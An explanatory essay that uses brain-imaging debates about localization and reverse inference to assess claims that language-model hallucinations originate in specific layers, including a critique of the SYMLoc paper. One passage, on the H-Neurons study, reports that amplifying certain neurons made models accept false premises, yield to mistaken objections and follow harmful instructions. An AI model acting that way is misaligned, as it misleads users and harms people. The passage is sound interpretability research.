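# What brain imaging's localization disputes teach about tracing AI failures to layers

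## What it means to say a failure began in a layer

Large language models are neural networks that write text one piece at a time. A model may state an invented fact as though it were true (a hallucination), or get a question wrong that it answers correctly when the wording is different. Researchers with access to a network can inspect every number inside it, so those who study such failures often look for where they start. They usually search layer by layer, where a layer is one of the stacked processing steps that all the text passes through. Typically, they compute some quantity separately at each layer, find the layer where it peaks, and conclude that the failure originates there. In this report, "layer statistic" means such a quantity, and "origin claim" means such a conclusion.

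Neuroscientists have made inferences of this kind since the early 1990s, when functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) let them map activity in the human brain. When a patch of cortex responded more during a task than during rest, researchers concluded that a mental process took place there. The field then argued for decades about when such conclusions hold. Much of that argument also applies to artificial neural networks, but identifying which parts apply requires some knowledge of both brain imaging and these networks.

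### From a prompt to the next word

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers that encodes what the token is and where it appears. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes this list as the starting state of the residual stream, the running representation at each token position. Every layer reads from the stream, computes something, and adds the result back in. After the last layer, the network converts the stream at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities. The model picks a token, appends it to the text, and repeats the process.

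Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions: at any given word it can read the streams of that word and of all earlier words, but of no later ones. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time and transforms what is already there. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of methods for finding and changing the parts of a model behind a behaviour, writes the whole update as two additions. If x is the stream that enters a layer, then

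x′ = x + attention(x)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

and x″ is what the next layer receives. (Real models also rescale the stream along the way, a step that *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) likewise leaves out of its equations for simplicity.) The numbers a part of the network produces on a given input are its activations. The weights are the numbers that training fixed in advance, and they determine what each layer computes.

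Nothing in these equations erases anything from the stream, so a layer can undo an earlier contribution only by adding its opposite. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) compares the stream to a shared memory for this reason. The stream can also be split at any point into the outputs of all the earlier parts, as *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) points out. But attention and the MLP compute their contributions from the sum so far, so a change in what layer 2 adds can change what every later layer adds. The layer that contributed most to a wrong answer may therefore not be the layer where the failure began.

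### What an fMRI map shows

An fMRI scanner detects changes in blood oxygen, not the firing of neurons itself. Soares, Magalhães and colleagues (2016) explain in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* that active neurons use more energy, nearby vessels widen after a delay, and more oxygen-rich blood flows in than the tissue needs. The surplus oxygen raises the magnetic signal, which peaks about five or six seconds after the stimulus and takes about twelve to return to baseline.

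The scanner records this signal in voxels, blocks of tissue a few millimetres across, and a brain contains hundreds of thousands of them. Analysts fit the same statistical model to each voxel separately and ask whether its signal follows the task. In *SPM—30 years and beyond*, a review of the most influential software for this work, Zeidman, Ashburner and colleagues (2025) regret that the software encouraged the habit of showing only the voxels that pass a statistical threshold. This standard picture can hide problems such as areas where the signal dropped out altogether.

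The whole brain is active all the time, so an analyst can learn little from a raw signal. Researchers therefore scan people during the task of interest and during a control task, and map the difference. *How to design real-world functional near-infrared spectroscopy studies*, a primer on a related technique, explains that the two tasks should share their inputs (such as pictures on a screen) and outputs (such as a button press) and differ only in the thinking that happens between input and output. If a region responds more in the target task, that is some evidence that it is involved in that thinking.

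The subtraction rests on an assumption psychologists call pure insertion, that one can add a mental component to a task without altering how the other components run. *The trouble with cognitive subtraction* (1996) tested this assumption and found a counterexample. Recognising an object activates part of the lower temporal lobe, while retrieving the sound of a word does not by itself activate that region. Yet when people had to retrieve the name of the object they were recognising, the response there changed markedly. The components interacted, and a design that only subtracts one task from another cannot reveal an interaction. The paper instead proposed a factorial design, in which the experimenter varies both components and measures every combination.

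Even a clear difference in signal is hard to interpret. Epp, Castrillón and colleagues (2025), in *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex*, scanned 40 people during mental arithmetic and a control task. The signal rose by about 0.37 percent in the regions where it increased. But in about 40 percent of the voxels with a significant signal change, estimated oxygen consumption moved in the opposite direction. If tissue works harder but its blood supply barely increases, the blood leaves with less oxygen and the signal falls. The oxygen estimates combine several MRI measurements by formula and don't come from PET, the radioactive-tracer method that is the gold standard, so the 40 percent figure may change. Logothetis (2012), in *What We Can and What We Can’t Do with fMRI*, had already argued that better scanners would not fix such problems. The signal may not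 distinguish excitation from inhibition, and in some recordings it stayed at full strength where the neurons had stopped firing entirely.

Even if the scanner measured neural activity perfectly, the map would still show only association. Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues (2015) start from a standard definition in *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging*: X is a cause of Y if setting X from outside changes the distribution of Y. In a subtraction experiment, the experimenter sets only the task, not the neural activity. The data therefore support the claim that the task changed the activity in a region, but not the claim that this activity produced the person's answer.

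The map also doesn't distinguish a region that responds directly to the task from one that responds only to another region. Weichwald and colleagues illustrate this with scalp electrical recordings of people who were told either to rest or to plan a reaching movement. Many brain rhythms changed with the instruction. Further analysis suggested that the rhythms over sensorimotor or visual cortex responded to it directly, while those in several higher areas changed only because other brain processes had changed. A map showing only which rhythms changed would have marked them all the same way. Showing that a region causes a behaviour requires interfering with the region and seeing what happens to the behaviour. *The return of the lesion for localization and therapy*, which argues for going back to the study of brain damage, describes imaging as having a "causality gap" for this reason.

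### Five senses of "originates"

An origin claim about a network can mean at least five things, and published claims seldom say which. For a layer L:

- Divergence: failing runs and succeeding runs match up to L and first differ there.
- Readability: L is the first layer at which an observer can read the failure off the activations, for instance with a probe, which is a simple classifier trained to predict some property from them.
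- Restoration: replacing the activations at L with those from a successful run (activation patching) brings back the right answer.
- Removal: taking L's contribution out of the computation (ablation) ends the failure.
- Weights: the learned numbers at fault are in L.

A researcher can establish divergence and readability from recordings alone, as with an fMRI map, but must intervene to establish restoration or removal. The weights sense also requires a standard for what each layer should have done, which is awkward to define.

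These senses can pick out different layers, so it matters which one a paper means. An invented three-layer network shows how. It has to complete the sentence "Australia's capital is", where the right answer is Canberra and the tempting wrong answer is Sydney. We track two numbers in the residual stream at the last word, "is". The lead is Canberra's score minus Sydney's, so the network answers correctly if the lead ends above zero. The cue measures how clearly the prompt asks for a capital. Both start at zero.

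Layer 1 brings in the word "Australia" and subtracts 2 from Canberra's lead over Sydney because, we suppose, Sydney appears beside "Australia" in the training text far more often than Canberra does. It makes this error on every prompt about Australian cities. Layer 2 brings in the word "capital", which sets the cue to 1, and adds 0.5 to the lead. Layer 3, the corrector, adds 3 if the cue is above 0.5 and nothing otherwise. The final lead is −2 + 0.5 + 3 = 1.5, so the network answers Canberra.

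Now somebody misspells the prompt as "Australia's capitol is". Layer 2 responds more weakly to the misspelled word and sets the cue to only 0.4. Layer 3 adds nothing, the lead ends at −1.5, and the network answers Sydney.

| Stream at "is" | Lead, correct spelling | Cue, correct spelling | Lead, misspelled | Cue, misspelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After layer 1 | −2 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
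| After layer 2 | −1.5 | 1 | −1.5 | 0.4 |
| After layer 3 | 1.5 | 1 | −1.5 | 0.4 |

By divergence, the failure originates in layer 2. The two runs are identical after layer 1 and the cue separates them one step later. (This holds at the word "is". At the misspelled word itself the streams differ before any layer has run.)

If a failure begins where it first becomes readable, this one begins at layer 1, where Sydney is already ahead. But Sydney is equally far ahead at that layer in the run that succeeds, so a probe trained to tell failing runs from succeeding ones would only begin to work at layer 2. The readability sense is therefore ambiguous until the researcher says whether the probe should detect the wrong answer or predict that the run will end in it.

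The restoration test copies each layer's contribution, one at a time, from the good run into the bad one. Layer 1's contribution is the same in both runs, so copying it changes nothing. Copying layer 2's raises the cue to 1, layer 3 then adds its 3, and the answer is Canberra. Copying layer 3's supplies the missing 3 directly and also gives Canberra, so layers 2 and 3 both pass the test.

Removing layers one at a time points back to layer 1. Without it, the model answers the misspelled prompt correctly, with a lead of 0.5. Without layer 2 the lead is −2, and without layer 3 it is −1.5, so the failure persists in both cases. On the correctly spelled prompt, however, removing layer 2 or layer 3 causes the failure, while removing layer 1 does no harm. An experimenter who looks for the layer whose loss produces the wrong answer, as a neurologist would with a brain injury, will therefore never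 suspect layer 1.

In the weights sense, the question of where the failure began has no answer unless the toy network has a training history. Lowering layer 3's threshold would fix the answer to the misspelled prompt, and so would strengthening layer 2's response to "capitol" or cutting layer 1's push towards Sydney from 2 to below 0.5. But suppose an earlier version of the network had a layer 3 threshold of 0.3 and got both spellings right, and later training raised the threshold to 0.5. Then it is fair to say that the fault is in layer 3. Such a history is rarely available for a real model, and researchers can easily end up using "the weights at fault" to mean the weights they found convenient to edit.

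### The error and the missing correction

Under the definition of cause that Weichwald and colleagues use, layers 1 and 3 are both causes of the failure in this example, even though layer 1 wrote the error and layer 3 only failed to correct it. Setting layer 1's contribution to zero changes the answer, and so does setting layer 3's contribution to 3. Which layer explains the failure depends on the question, just as a wrong name in a newspaper can be explained by the reporter who typed it or the copy editor who let it through. Layer 1 explains why the network leans towards Sydney at all. It doesn't explain why the network failed on this prompt after succeeding on the other, because layer 1 did the same thing both times. The difference was that this prompt had a weak cue and layer 3 didn't correct the error.

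This matters for layer statistics because many of them measure how much a layer does, and when a correction is missing, a layer does nothing. In the failing run, the sizes of the layers' changes to the lead are 2, 0.5 and 0, with the peak at layer 1. Subtracting the sizes in the succeeding run from these, as in an fMRI contrast, gives 0, 0 and −3, which puts the whole effect in layer 3. Both results are accurate, and a paper could present either layer as the place where the hallucination begins. The second result also has the problem of indirect effects seen in the scalp recordings. Layer 3 changed only because layer 2 did, but the lead alone doesn't show this because layer 2 contributed to the failure entirely through the cue.

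*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper, compares the statistical problems of interpretability research with those of fMRI. It treats measuring one quantity and making a claim about another as a distinct error. Its example is a study that shows a concept can be decoded from a network and reports that the network computes it. Collecting more data would not correct this kind of error.

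### How far the comparison with brains goes

A network is in several respects much easier to study than a brain. A researcher can record every activation exactly, without scanner noise or the need to infer activity from blood flow, then run the same prompt again with a single number changed and see what follows. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* formally describes a network together with a distribution of inputs as a structural causal model, meaning a set of variables plus the rules by which each depends on the others. Neuroscientists have to work out from data which region influences which, while a network's code already specifies the diagram of influences. Researchers who claim that a failure began in a particular layer therefore have less excuse for stopping at association. The prompts are still a sample, though, and a result from 200 of them may not hold for the next 200.

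"First" also has a clearer meaning in a transformer than in the brain. Logothetis stresses that connections in the brain mostly run both ways and that feedback within the cortex is massive, so the order of events there is hard to define and even harder to recover from a signal that peaks seconds late. In a transformer, information at one token position passes only from earlier layers to later ones. But each token the model writes becomes part of the input for everything after it, so a mistake made in a late layer at one token can enter the first layer at the next. A claim about where a failure began is therefore incomplete unless it names the token position as well as the layer.

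In other respects, localization is harder in a network than in a brain. The signal from a voxel comes roughly from the tissue at that spot. A measurement of the residual stream at layer 20 includes everything layers 1 to 19 added that has not since been cancelled, so a peak there may come mostly from earlier layers. Measuring only what layer 20 adds avoids this problem, but what it adds still depends on everything upstream.

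It is also unclear whether a layer is a sensible unit. Heit (2015), in *Brain Imaging, Forward Inference, and Theories of Reasoning*, explains that imaging studies that use maps to choose between psychological theories must assume that different regions do not carry out the same mental process, at least within the comparison at hand. Critics have disputed even this weak assumption for the brain, where anatomy gives some independent grounds for drawing boundaries. A transformer's layers all have the same design, and an engineer decided how many to stack. Nothing in training requires a job such as "correct the city" to stay inside one layer. The job could be spread thinly over ten layers, and a chart with one value per layer would still have a highest point.

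## A claim that hallucination originates in layers 2 to 4

In *SYMLoc*, Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2025) trace hallucination in language models to layers 2 to 4, far below the layers that determine the output word. The paper is worth examining closely because its design is simple and many readers would draw the same conclusion from the clear peak in its chart.

### What the statistic measures

The researchers tested five models whose weights anyone can download: three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 (2, 9 and 27 billion parameters) and two of Meta's Llama models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They took 1,000 questions from HaluEval and 817 from TruthfulQA, two standard tests of hallucination. TruthfulQA covers popular misconceptions, such as the idea that people use only 10 percent of their brains. Each question appeared in three formats (an open question, a multiple-choice question and a list with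 an odd one out), for a total of 5,451 inputs.

The authors suspected that models have trouble with certain kinds of words, which they call symbolic: modifiers, named entities, numbers, negations such as "not", and markers of exceptions such as "except" or "but". They labelled these words, mostly with standard language software, and measured how much attention each kind received at every layer.

A layer runs several attention units, called heads, side by side. For each token, a head spreads a total weight of 1 over that token and the ones before it. Write A(i, j) for the weight that token i gives to token j. If a prompt has T tokens, S of them symbolic, and the layer has H heads, the attention that an average symbolic token receives is

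a = [1 / (H × T × S)] × Σ A(i, j)

where the sum runs over all heads, all tokens i and the symbolic tokens j. Each prompt gives one such value per layer for each kind of word. The layer statistic is the standard deviation of those values,

SD = √[ (1/N) × Σ (aₖ − ā)² ]

where N is the number of values and ā is their mean. (The authors repeated the process four times for robustness, but attention over a fixed prompt should come out the same on every run.)

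In Gemma-2-2B the standard deviation peaked near 0.17 at layer 2 and settled at 0.05 to 0.08 in deeper layers. It peaked at about 0.15 in Gemma-2-9B and at 0.16 to 0.17 in both Llama models. All of these peaks fell within layers 2 to 4. The charts do not include the 27-billion-parameter model. Lamba and colleagues describe the peak as instability and conclude that "hallucinations originate in early layers (2–4) rather than late-stage decoding".

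The standard deviation called "instability" is calculated across prompts, although the word suggests fluctuation while the model handles a single question. A high value means that the prompts differ in how much attention their negations or numbers receive, which could happen even if the model processed every prompt in an orderly way.

### From the peak to the origin

An fMRI study would at least subtract a control task. Here the standard deviation pools every prompt, whether the model answered it correctly or not, so the curve doesn't distinguish failure from success. Comparing the two was barely possible for the two smaller Gemma models on TruthfulQA's open questions, where they failed at least 99 percent of the time in all five categories. Their 99.07 percent failure rate on questions with a negation is consistent with 106 failures in 107 questions, or one success. (The rates are a little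 uncertain, since the paper's text and table sometimes disagree. For exceptions in Gemma-2-2B, one gives 95.45 percent and the other 100.) But the models got between 9 and 30 percent of HaluEval's open questions right, depending on the model and category, so the paper could have shown separate curves for correct answers and failures there.

Comparing the two Llama models is a rough substitute. Lamba and colleagues describe their curves as nearly identical, yet Llama-3.1-8B failed on 83 percent of HaluEval questions containing a modifier and Llama-2-7B on 73 percent. Two models are too few to prove anything, but the curves don't seem to reflect whatever makes the failure rates differ.

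The paper compares symbolic words with other words in one place. For an example question of each kind, it reports the attention on the symbolic word at layer 3 or 4 and the attention on the most-attended token in the same layer. In "Which of these countries is not a member of the Arctic Council?", for instance, Gemma-2-2B gave "not" 0.045 and "which" 0.115. But any word chosen in advance will usually get less attention than the most-attended token in the sentence. A fair comparison would also choose ordinary words in advance and test whether their standard deviation peaks in layers 2 to 4 too. The paper doesn't report doing this, running the same analysis on an untrained network, or changing anything inside a model to see whether the answers improve.

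They also treat two peaks in the same curve differently, attributing the renewed rise in standard deviation at the end of the network to "output dynamics rather than causal instability". They may well be right, but the standard deviation alone can't distinguish a causal peak from a harmless one. If ordinary processing can produce a large spread in the last layers, it can also do so in the first few. They place the late rise at layer 32 in all models, although Gemma-2-2B has only 26 layers. Llama-3.1-8B has a further rise between layers 10 and 17, and Llama-2-7B has one after layer 24, which they describe as delayed misalignment.

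Finally, the curves correlate strongly between models, with r above 0.8, and the paper presents this as a sign that the early instability is a structural property of transformers. The correlation does suggest a structural property, but that property may have nothing to do with hallucination. Transformers share many behaviors that appear at a fixed depth on any input, including inputs they handle well.

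### Prompt length and word order

One such habit, together with arithmetic, could produce much of the curve's shape. Suppose every token counted as symbolic. Each token's attention weights sum to 1 in each head, so the weights for T tokens sum to T, and the formula divides that total by T × T. The average attention per token is therefore 1/T in every layer of every model. A 10-token prompt averages 0.1 and a 40-token prompt averages 0.025, whatever the words mean. The questions in this study ran from under 10 tokens to over 50, so their attention values would have differed even if the models had treated all words alike.

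Length alone gives the same spread at every layer, so it can't produce a peak. But *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies a change that happens at the depth of the peak. In many transformers, the first token draws far more attention than its meaning warrants, a pattern called an attention sink. In Llama-2-7B, one of the models in the hallucination study, attention to the first token starts low and jumps around layer 2. Sinks appear even when the input is random tokens. Once the first token takes most of the attention, less is left for the other tokens, and the differences between prompts shrink too.

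The table shows the effect for three invented prompts in which all words after the first receive equal attention.

| Prompt length | Average over all tokens | Each later word, first token takes 10% | Each later word, first token takes 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.022 |
| 20 tokens | 0.050 | 0.047 | 0.011 |
| 40 tokens | 0.025 | 0.023 | 0.005 |
| Standard deviation | 0.031 | 0.032 | 0.007 |

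The spread is 4.5 times as large before the sink forms as after it, even when no hallucination occurs. Lamba and colleagues report a sudden drop in attention to symbolic words at layers 3 and 4, which they interpret as the model losing track of the important words, but a newly formed sink would cause the same drop.

This explanation is a hypothesis, and it has gaps. The depth of the sink differs between models. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that the first token's activations grow several hundredfold at one layer, and the sink appears in the next. This happens across model families, but in Qwen3-4B the growth occurs at layer 7, so one would have to check the Gemma models before applying the idea to them. The size is also wrong, since my three prompts give a standard deviation of 0.03 and the reported peak is 0.17.

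Word order could account for part of the remaining gap between 0.03 and 0.17. A token receives attention only from itself and the tokens after it, so words near the start have more chances to receive it. If every token in a 20-token prompt spread its attention evenly over the tokens available to it, the first would receive 0.18 on average, the tenth 0.038 and the last 0.0025. When the paper compared a symbolic word with the most-attended token, the most-attended token came earlier in the question in at least 15 of 20 cases.

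A few unusual prompts may also contribute to the peak. At layers 10 and 20 of Gemma-2-2B, symbolic words typically received attention of around 0.01, while the standard deviation in the deeper layers was 0.05 to 0.08. Attention can't fall below zero, so a spread that large must come from a minority of prompts with values far above the rest. It would make sense to examine those prompts first when trying to explain the peak.

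The paper concludes that question length has little effect on how often models fail, but its figures don't settle this. For Gemma-2-2B on HaluEval, it reports an 82 percent failure rate on questions with a negation, but rates between 2 and 35 percent in every length band. An overall rate can't exceed the rate in every band, so the two sets of figures must have different denominators. The length-band rates probably count failures on negation questions as a share of all questions of that length.

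Li and colleagues also claim that attention sinks originate in an early layer, but they tested the claim by changing the network. They reasoned that the first token becomes a sink because it has no earlier tokens to average over, which leaves its activations unusually variable. When they stopped the token at index 10 from attending to earlier tokens, it became a sink as well. Amplifying the variance of its activations also made it a sink, but making the activations larger did not.

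### The case for an early origin

The early-layer hypothesis is reasonable. Early layers begin to combine words into phrases, and if a model fails to attach "not" to the right part of a question, the error is hard to correct later because each layer builds on what the previous ones added. Lamba and colleagues cite earlier work in which models gather facts about a subject in early layers and extract the answer in later ones. They considered activation patching but chose attention because it is easier to connect with particular words, which is true. They write that high variance "could signal" instability and that the early peak "may contribute" to the onset of hallucination, but their abstract and conclusion are much less cautious. They also acknowledge that many questions contain several kinds of symbolic word, which makes the triggers hard to separate.

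In the data, attention to these words varies most between prompts in the first few layers, and the models often fail on questions containing them. Showing that the two are connected would require, at a minimum, comparing right and wrong answers to questions of similar length and wording.

### Other statistics, other depths

Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *HalluSAE*, did compare right with wrong answers, in one of the same models (Gemma-2-9B) and on the same benchmark (HaluEval), and they located the critical change about twenty layers later. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the residual stream as a long list of features, most of them zero for any given input. At each layer they measured the squared distance between an answer's features and the average for correct answers, then subtracted the correct answers' figure from the hallucinated answers' figure.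 The difference stayed near zero through layer 22, grew from 5,862 at layer 23 to 121,245 at layer 35, and levelled off over the last six layers.

Early layers can still hold information about the error even when the gap is small. In the same study, a classifier trained on 100 features from layers 0 to 12 reached an AUC of 0.81, while features from layers 23 to 35 reached 0.93. AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing would score 0.5. Squared distance also exaggerates growth, since it quadruples when all the differences double.

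Ordinary probes on the residual stream perform best in the middle layers instead. Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Activation Cancellation for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Language Models*, trained one at every layer of three models, using true and false answers from TruthfulQA. The best layers were 6 of 12 in OPT-125M, 17 of 32 in Phi-3-mini and 15 of 32 in LLaMA 3-8B. They emphasise that all three are near 50 percent depth. But the curve for LLaMA 3-8B is fairly flat, with an AUC of 0.81 at layer 6, 0.898 at layer 15 and 0.835 at the final layer. Layer 14 is within 0.004 of layer 15 on a held-out set of about 150 examples, so the peak is weak evidence that hallucination is located at layer 15 in particular.

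The best depth also depends on the task. Singh, Paudel and Roy (2026), in *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*, had small models read text written by other models, along with the source documents, and looked for the layer where attention to the source best separated faithful from hallucinated text. For question answering, that layer was between 67 and 86 percent of the way through the five models they list. For prose generated from structured data, it differed even between two models from the same family, at 12 percent in LLaMA-3-8B and 43 percent in LLaMA-3-3B. Because the small models were reading other models' hallucinations, these depths may not apply to a model producing its own.

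Pooling the tasks moved the peak again. On RAGTruth, a benchmark that mixes several of them, the best layer was between 18 and 38 percent depth, and in four of the five models it was shallower than the best layer for any single task. An average over 5,451 inputs in three formats could likewise peak at a layer where none of the formats peaks on its own.

Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Semantics Tracing*, find no single layer where hallucination starts. At each layer, they find the vocabulary words that best match the residual stream and calculate what share of the match comes from words that fit the context. In one prompt, the word "river" shows that "bank" means a riverbank, but Qwen3-0.6B answers as if it meant a financial institution. River-related words still dominate at layer 15, but words about money have taken over at layers 23 and 27.

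The authors mark three points along this drift, called onset, inversion and commitment, but the exact layers depend on thresholds they chose. They place inversion where the share falls below 0.8, when the right meaning still holds about four-fifths of the total. Their score at the last layer correlates strongly with errors (r = −0.86), but this is expected one step before the output and is weak evidence of when the drift began. They advise readers to treat the maps as evidence that needs corroboration.

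Findings also vary for models that take both images and text. In *HALMES* (2026), normal outputs show more attention to the image in early layers, and hallucinated ones show more in middle and deep layers. *When Looking Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that two summaries of the same attention, its total amount and how sharply it varies across the image, point to different layers. Pang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) intervened on the model's activations in *Steering the Verifiability of Multimodal AI Hallucinations*. They computed the average difference between activations on hallucinated and accurate descriptions, then removed that direction from the residual stream. This worked best with directions taken from middle-to-late layers. But they removed the chosen direction at every layer, so the result shows where they could best measure the direction, not where the error entered.

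A study's definitions can also predetermine its findings. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models Via Decoder Layer Skipping* (2026) classes a layer as hallucinated if it sharply reverses the previous layer's change to the next-word probabilities. A layer that corrects an earlier mistake would also meet this test.

### Which findings can hold together

Most of the measurements are compatible. A probe can detect a small but consistent difference, while squared distance mainly reflects the difference's size. Wrong answers could therefore be detectable by layer 12, easiest to detect halfway through the network, and furthest from the right answers near the end. A gradual drift could produce this pattern. The early peak in attention variance is also compatible, because it doesn't depend on which answers were wrong.

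The claims about origin are harder to reconcile. If "originates" means the point where failing and succeeding runs first differ, then layer 23 is too late for Gemma-2-9B, because features from the first 13 layers already separate the two groups fairly well. Even that doesn't prove an early failure, because if the wrong answers come from harder questions, a classifier could separate the groups by recognising the topic. Ruling this out requires pairs of nearly identical prompts, like the two spellings of "capital" in the toy network.

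An early fault and a late one can both contribute to the same error, as the weak cue and the missing correction did there. A model might represent "not" too weakly in layer 3 but go visibly wrong only in layer 25, where nothing suppresses a familiar but false answer. Lamba and colleagues could then be right that early layers matter, and Chen and colleagues right that the large change comes late. But the claim that hallucination in general begins early rather than late, or the reverse, can't be defended, because the differences between tasks make a single depth for all hallucinations look unlikely.

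### Origin as a stage of training

*H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses "origin" differently, to mean the stage of training at which the relevant parts of a model appeared. Developers first train a language model to predict text (pre-training), then adjust it to follow instructions. The paper examines which stage produces the neurons (individual units inside the MLPs) whose activity accompanies hallucination.

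They asked each model every trivia question ten times and kept 1,000 questions it always got right and 1,000 it always got wrong. A sparse classifier, one that sets most of its weights to zero, then picked out the neurons that best predicted a wrong answer. Across six models, fewer than 0.1 percent of neurons were enough to detect hallucinations on trivia questions with 70 to 84 percent accuracy, compared with 56 to 68 percent for the same number of random neurons. They also multiplied these neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3. Higher factors generally made the models more willing to accept false premises, give in to mistaken objections and follow harmful instructions, though the increase was not always steady. This is evidence that the neurons influence how readily a model goes along with a user, which is broader than hallucination.

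To find out when the neurons arose, Gao and colleagues applied the same classifiers to versions of the models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions. The classifiers still did better than chance, and the neurons' weights had mostly changed less than average during the later training, so the signal seems to come from pre-training. They suggest it arises because next-word prediction rewards fluent text whether or not it is true. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by training a model another way, and it does not show which layers turn the tendency into a particular wrong answer.

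## Reverse inference: reading a cause off an active region or layer

Suppose a researcher compares failing and succeeding runs and finds a real difference in the early layers. Researchers usually interpret such a difference using what people already believe about those layers. If earlier work linked early layers to grammar, the researcher is likely to conclude that the model processed the grammar incorrectly. Neuroscientists call this step reverse inference, which means concluding that a mental process took place because a region linked to it was active.

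The psychologist Russell Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, complained of an "epidemic" of such reasoning in fMRI papers, and admitted that his own papers were no exception. He broke it into three steps:

1. In this study, area Z was active during task A.
2. In other studies, area Z was active when people were presumably using mental process X.
3. Therefore task A engages process X.

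In one of his examples, people playing an economic game could punish players who had cheated them. Part of the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that responds to rewards, became active when the punishment was effective, and the researchers inferred that punishing cheats is rewarding. In another, the striatum was more active in rats suckling their pups than in rats given cocaine, and the researchers concluded that suckling is more rewarding than cocaine.

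Both conclusions may be true, but they don't follow from the premises. Logicians call this mistake affirming the consequent. Rain makes grass wet, but wet grass could also come from a sprinkler. The studies behind step 2 started with a process and found a region it activates. To infer the process from the region, one would also need to know that nothing else activates that region.

### How much an activation is worth

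An invalid argument can still provide some evidence, and Poldrack used Bayes' theorem to work out how much. Write X for "the process took place" and Z for "the area was active". Then

P(X | Z) = P(Z | X) × P(X) / [P(Z | X) × P(X) + P(Z | not X) × P(not X)]

P(X) is the prior, the probability we give the process before seeing the scan. P(Z | X) is how often the area is active when the process occurs, and P(Z | not X) is how often it is active when the process does not occur. Most imaging studies estimate only P(Z | X).

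To estimate both, Poldrack used BrainMap, a database that then held 3,222 experimental comparisons from 749 papers. He tested the well-known link between language and Broca's area, in the left frontal lobe, by counting the comparisons that reported activity inside a 20 mm cube there.

| | Language comparisons | Other comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Activated the area | 166 | 199 |
| Did not activate it | 703 | 2,154 |
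| Share that activated it | 19.1% | 8.5% |

Language comparisons activated the area about 2.3 times as often as the others. This ratio is the Bayes factor, the number by which the observation multiplies the odds. If we start at even odds (a prior of 0.5), seeing the area active moves us to 2.3 to 1, a probability of 0.69. With a prior of 0.2, the probability rises only to 0.36, so language would still be the less likely explanation. By a common convention, a Bayes factor below 3 is weak evidence and one above 10 is strong.

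The second case is closer to how people use reverse inference in practice. Researchers don't need brain imaging to show that reading involves language. They infer a process from a region's known function when the task didn't directly manipulate that process, which is also when the prior tends to be low. Across the whole database, more than half of the comparisons that activated Broca's area (199 of 365) had nothing to do with language.

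The size of the region matters too. Poldrack repeated the search with cubes of different widths around the same point, and the Bayes factor fell from 4.5 at 4 mm to 2.4 at 12 mm, 2.3 at 20 mm and 1.7 at 40 mm. A larger cube includes more tissue with other functions, so more kinds of task activate some part of it. The section of cortex that researchers often equate with Broca's area has about the volume of a 28 mm cube, so its Bayes factor probably lies near the bottom of this range.

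These figures depend on how the database sorts experiments. "Language" is a broad label, and one part of language, such as working out the sounds of a word, might be more or less strongly linked to the area. Poldrack therefore argued that reliable reverse inference would need a much more detailed catalogue of mental processes.

### Two newspaper articles and the insula

On 11 November 2007, the *New York Times* published an opinion article, "This Is Your Brain on Politics", about a study that scanned people while they looked at presidential candidates. Poldrack collected some of the article's claims in a lecture, *Inferring mental states from neuroimaging data*. One was that people who disliked John Edwards felt disgust at his picture, because it activated the insula, a fold of cortex deep in the side of the brain. Pictures of Fred Thompson raised activity in the inferior frontal cortex,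 which the article linked to empathy. That region includes Broca's area, so a reader of the BrainMap table could equally have concluded that Thompson made people think of words.

Three days later the paper printed a reply from 17 neuroscientists, including Poldrack. They objected that a brain region typically takes part in many mental states, so you can't tell from its activity which one a person is in. The article had treated amygdala activity as a sign of anxiety about a candidate, for instance, but the amygdala also responds to arousal and positive emotions. They added that the study apparently hadn't been peer reviewed and that the article gave too little detail for anyone to evaluate it.

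The same newspaper ran a similar piece in 2011. Its author had scanned 16 people as they heard and saw a ringing iPhone, found activity in the insula, and concluded that they loved their phones. Four years earlier, insula activity had been read as disgust at a politician. Poldrack and 44 colleagues wrote in again, pointing out that as many as a third of all imaging studies report activity in the insula, and that in studies of decision-making it more often accompanies negative emotions. If a region is active a third of the time when a process is absent, activity there supports that process with a Bayes factor of only about 3, even if the process always activates the region.

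### Is the cingulate selective for pain?

*Large-scale automated synthesis of human functional neuroimaging data* (Yarkoni, Poldrack and colleagues, 2011) introduced Neurosynth, software that extracts the coordinates of reported activations from published papers and counts the words the papers use. For any word and any spot in the brain, it can estimate how much an activation at that spot raises the chance that a paper uses the word. It therefore supplies the rate of activation when the process in question is absent, which most single studies lack.

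Lieberman and Eisenberger (2015), in *The dorsal anterior cingulate cortex is selective for pain*, applied reverse inference to a strip of cortex on the inner surface of each hemisphere. Other researchers had credited this region with executive control, detecting conflict, registering pain and picking out whatever is important (salience). Lieberman and Eisenberger accepted Poldrack's criticism and argued that the confusion came from reasoning in the wrong direction. They noted that knowing many tasks activate the region doesn't tell us what its activity indicates.

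They queried 10,903 studies at eight spots in the region. Pain passed their threshold for significance at seven of the eight, conflict at one, and executive control and salience at none. Among several hundred psychological terms, "pain" had the highest z-score at six spots. They suggested that many papers attributing other functions to the region had found activity in the motor areas just above it.

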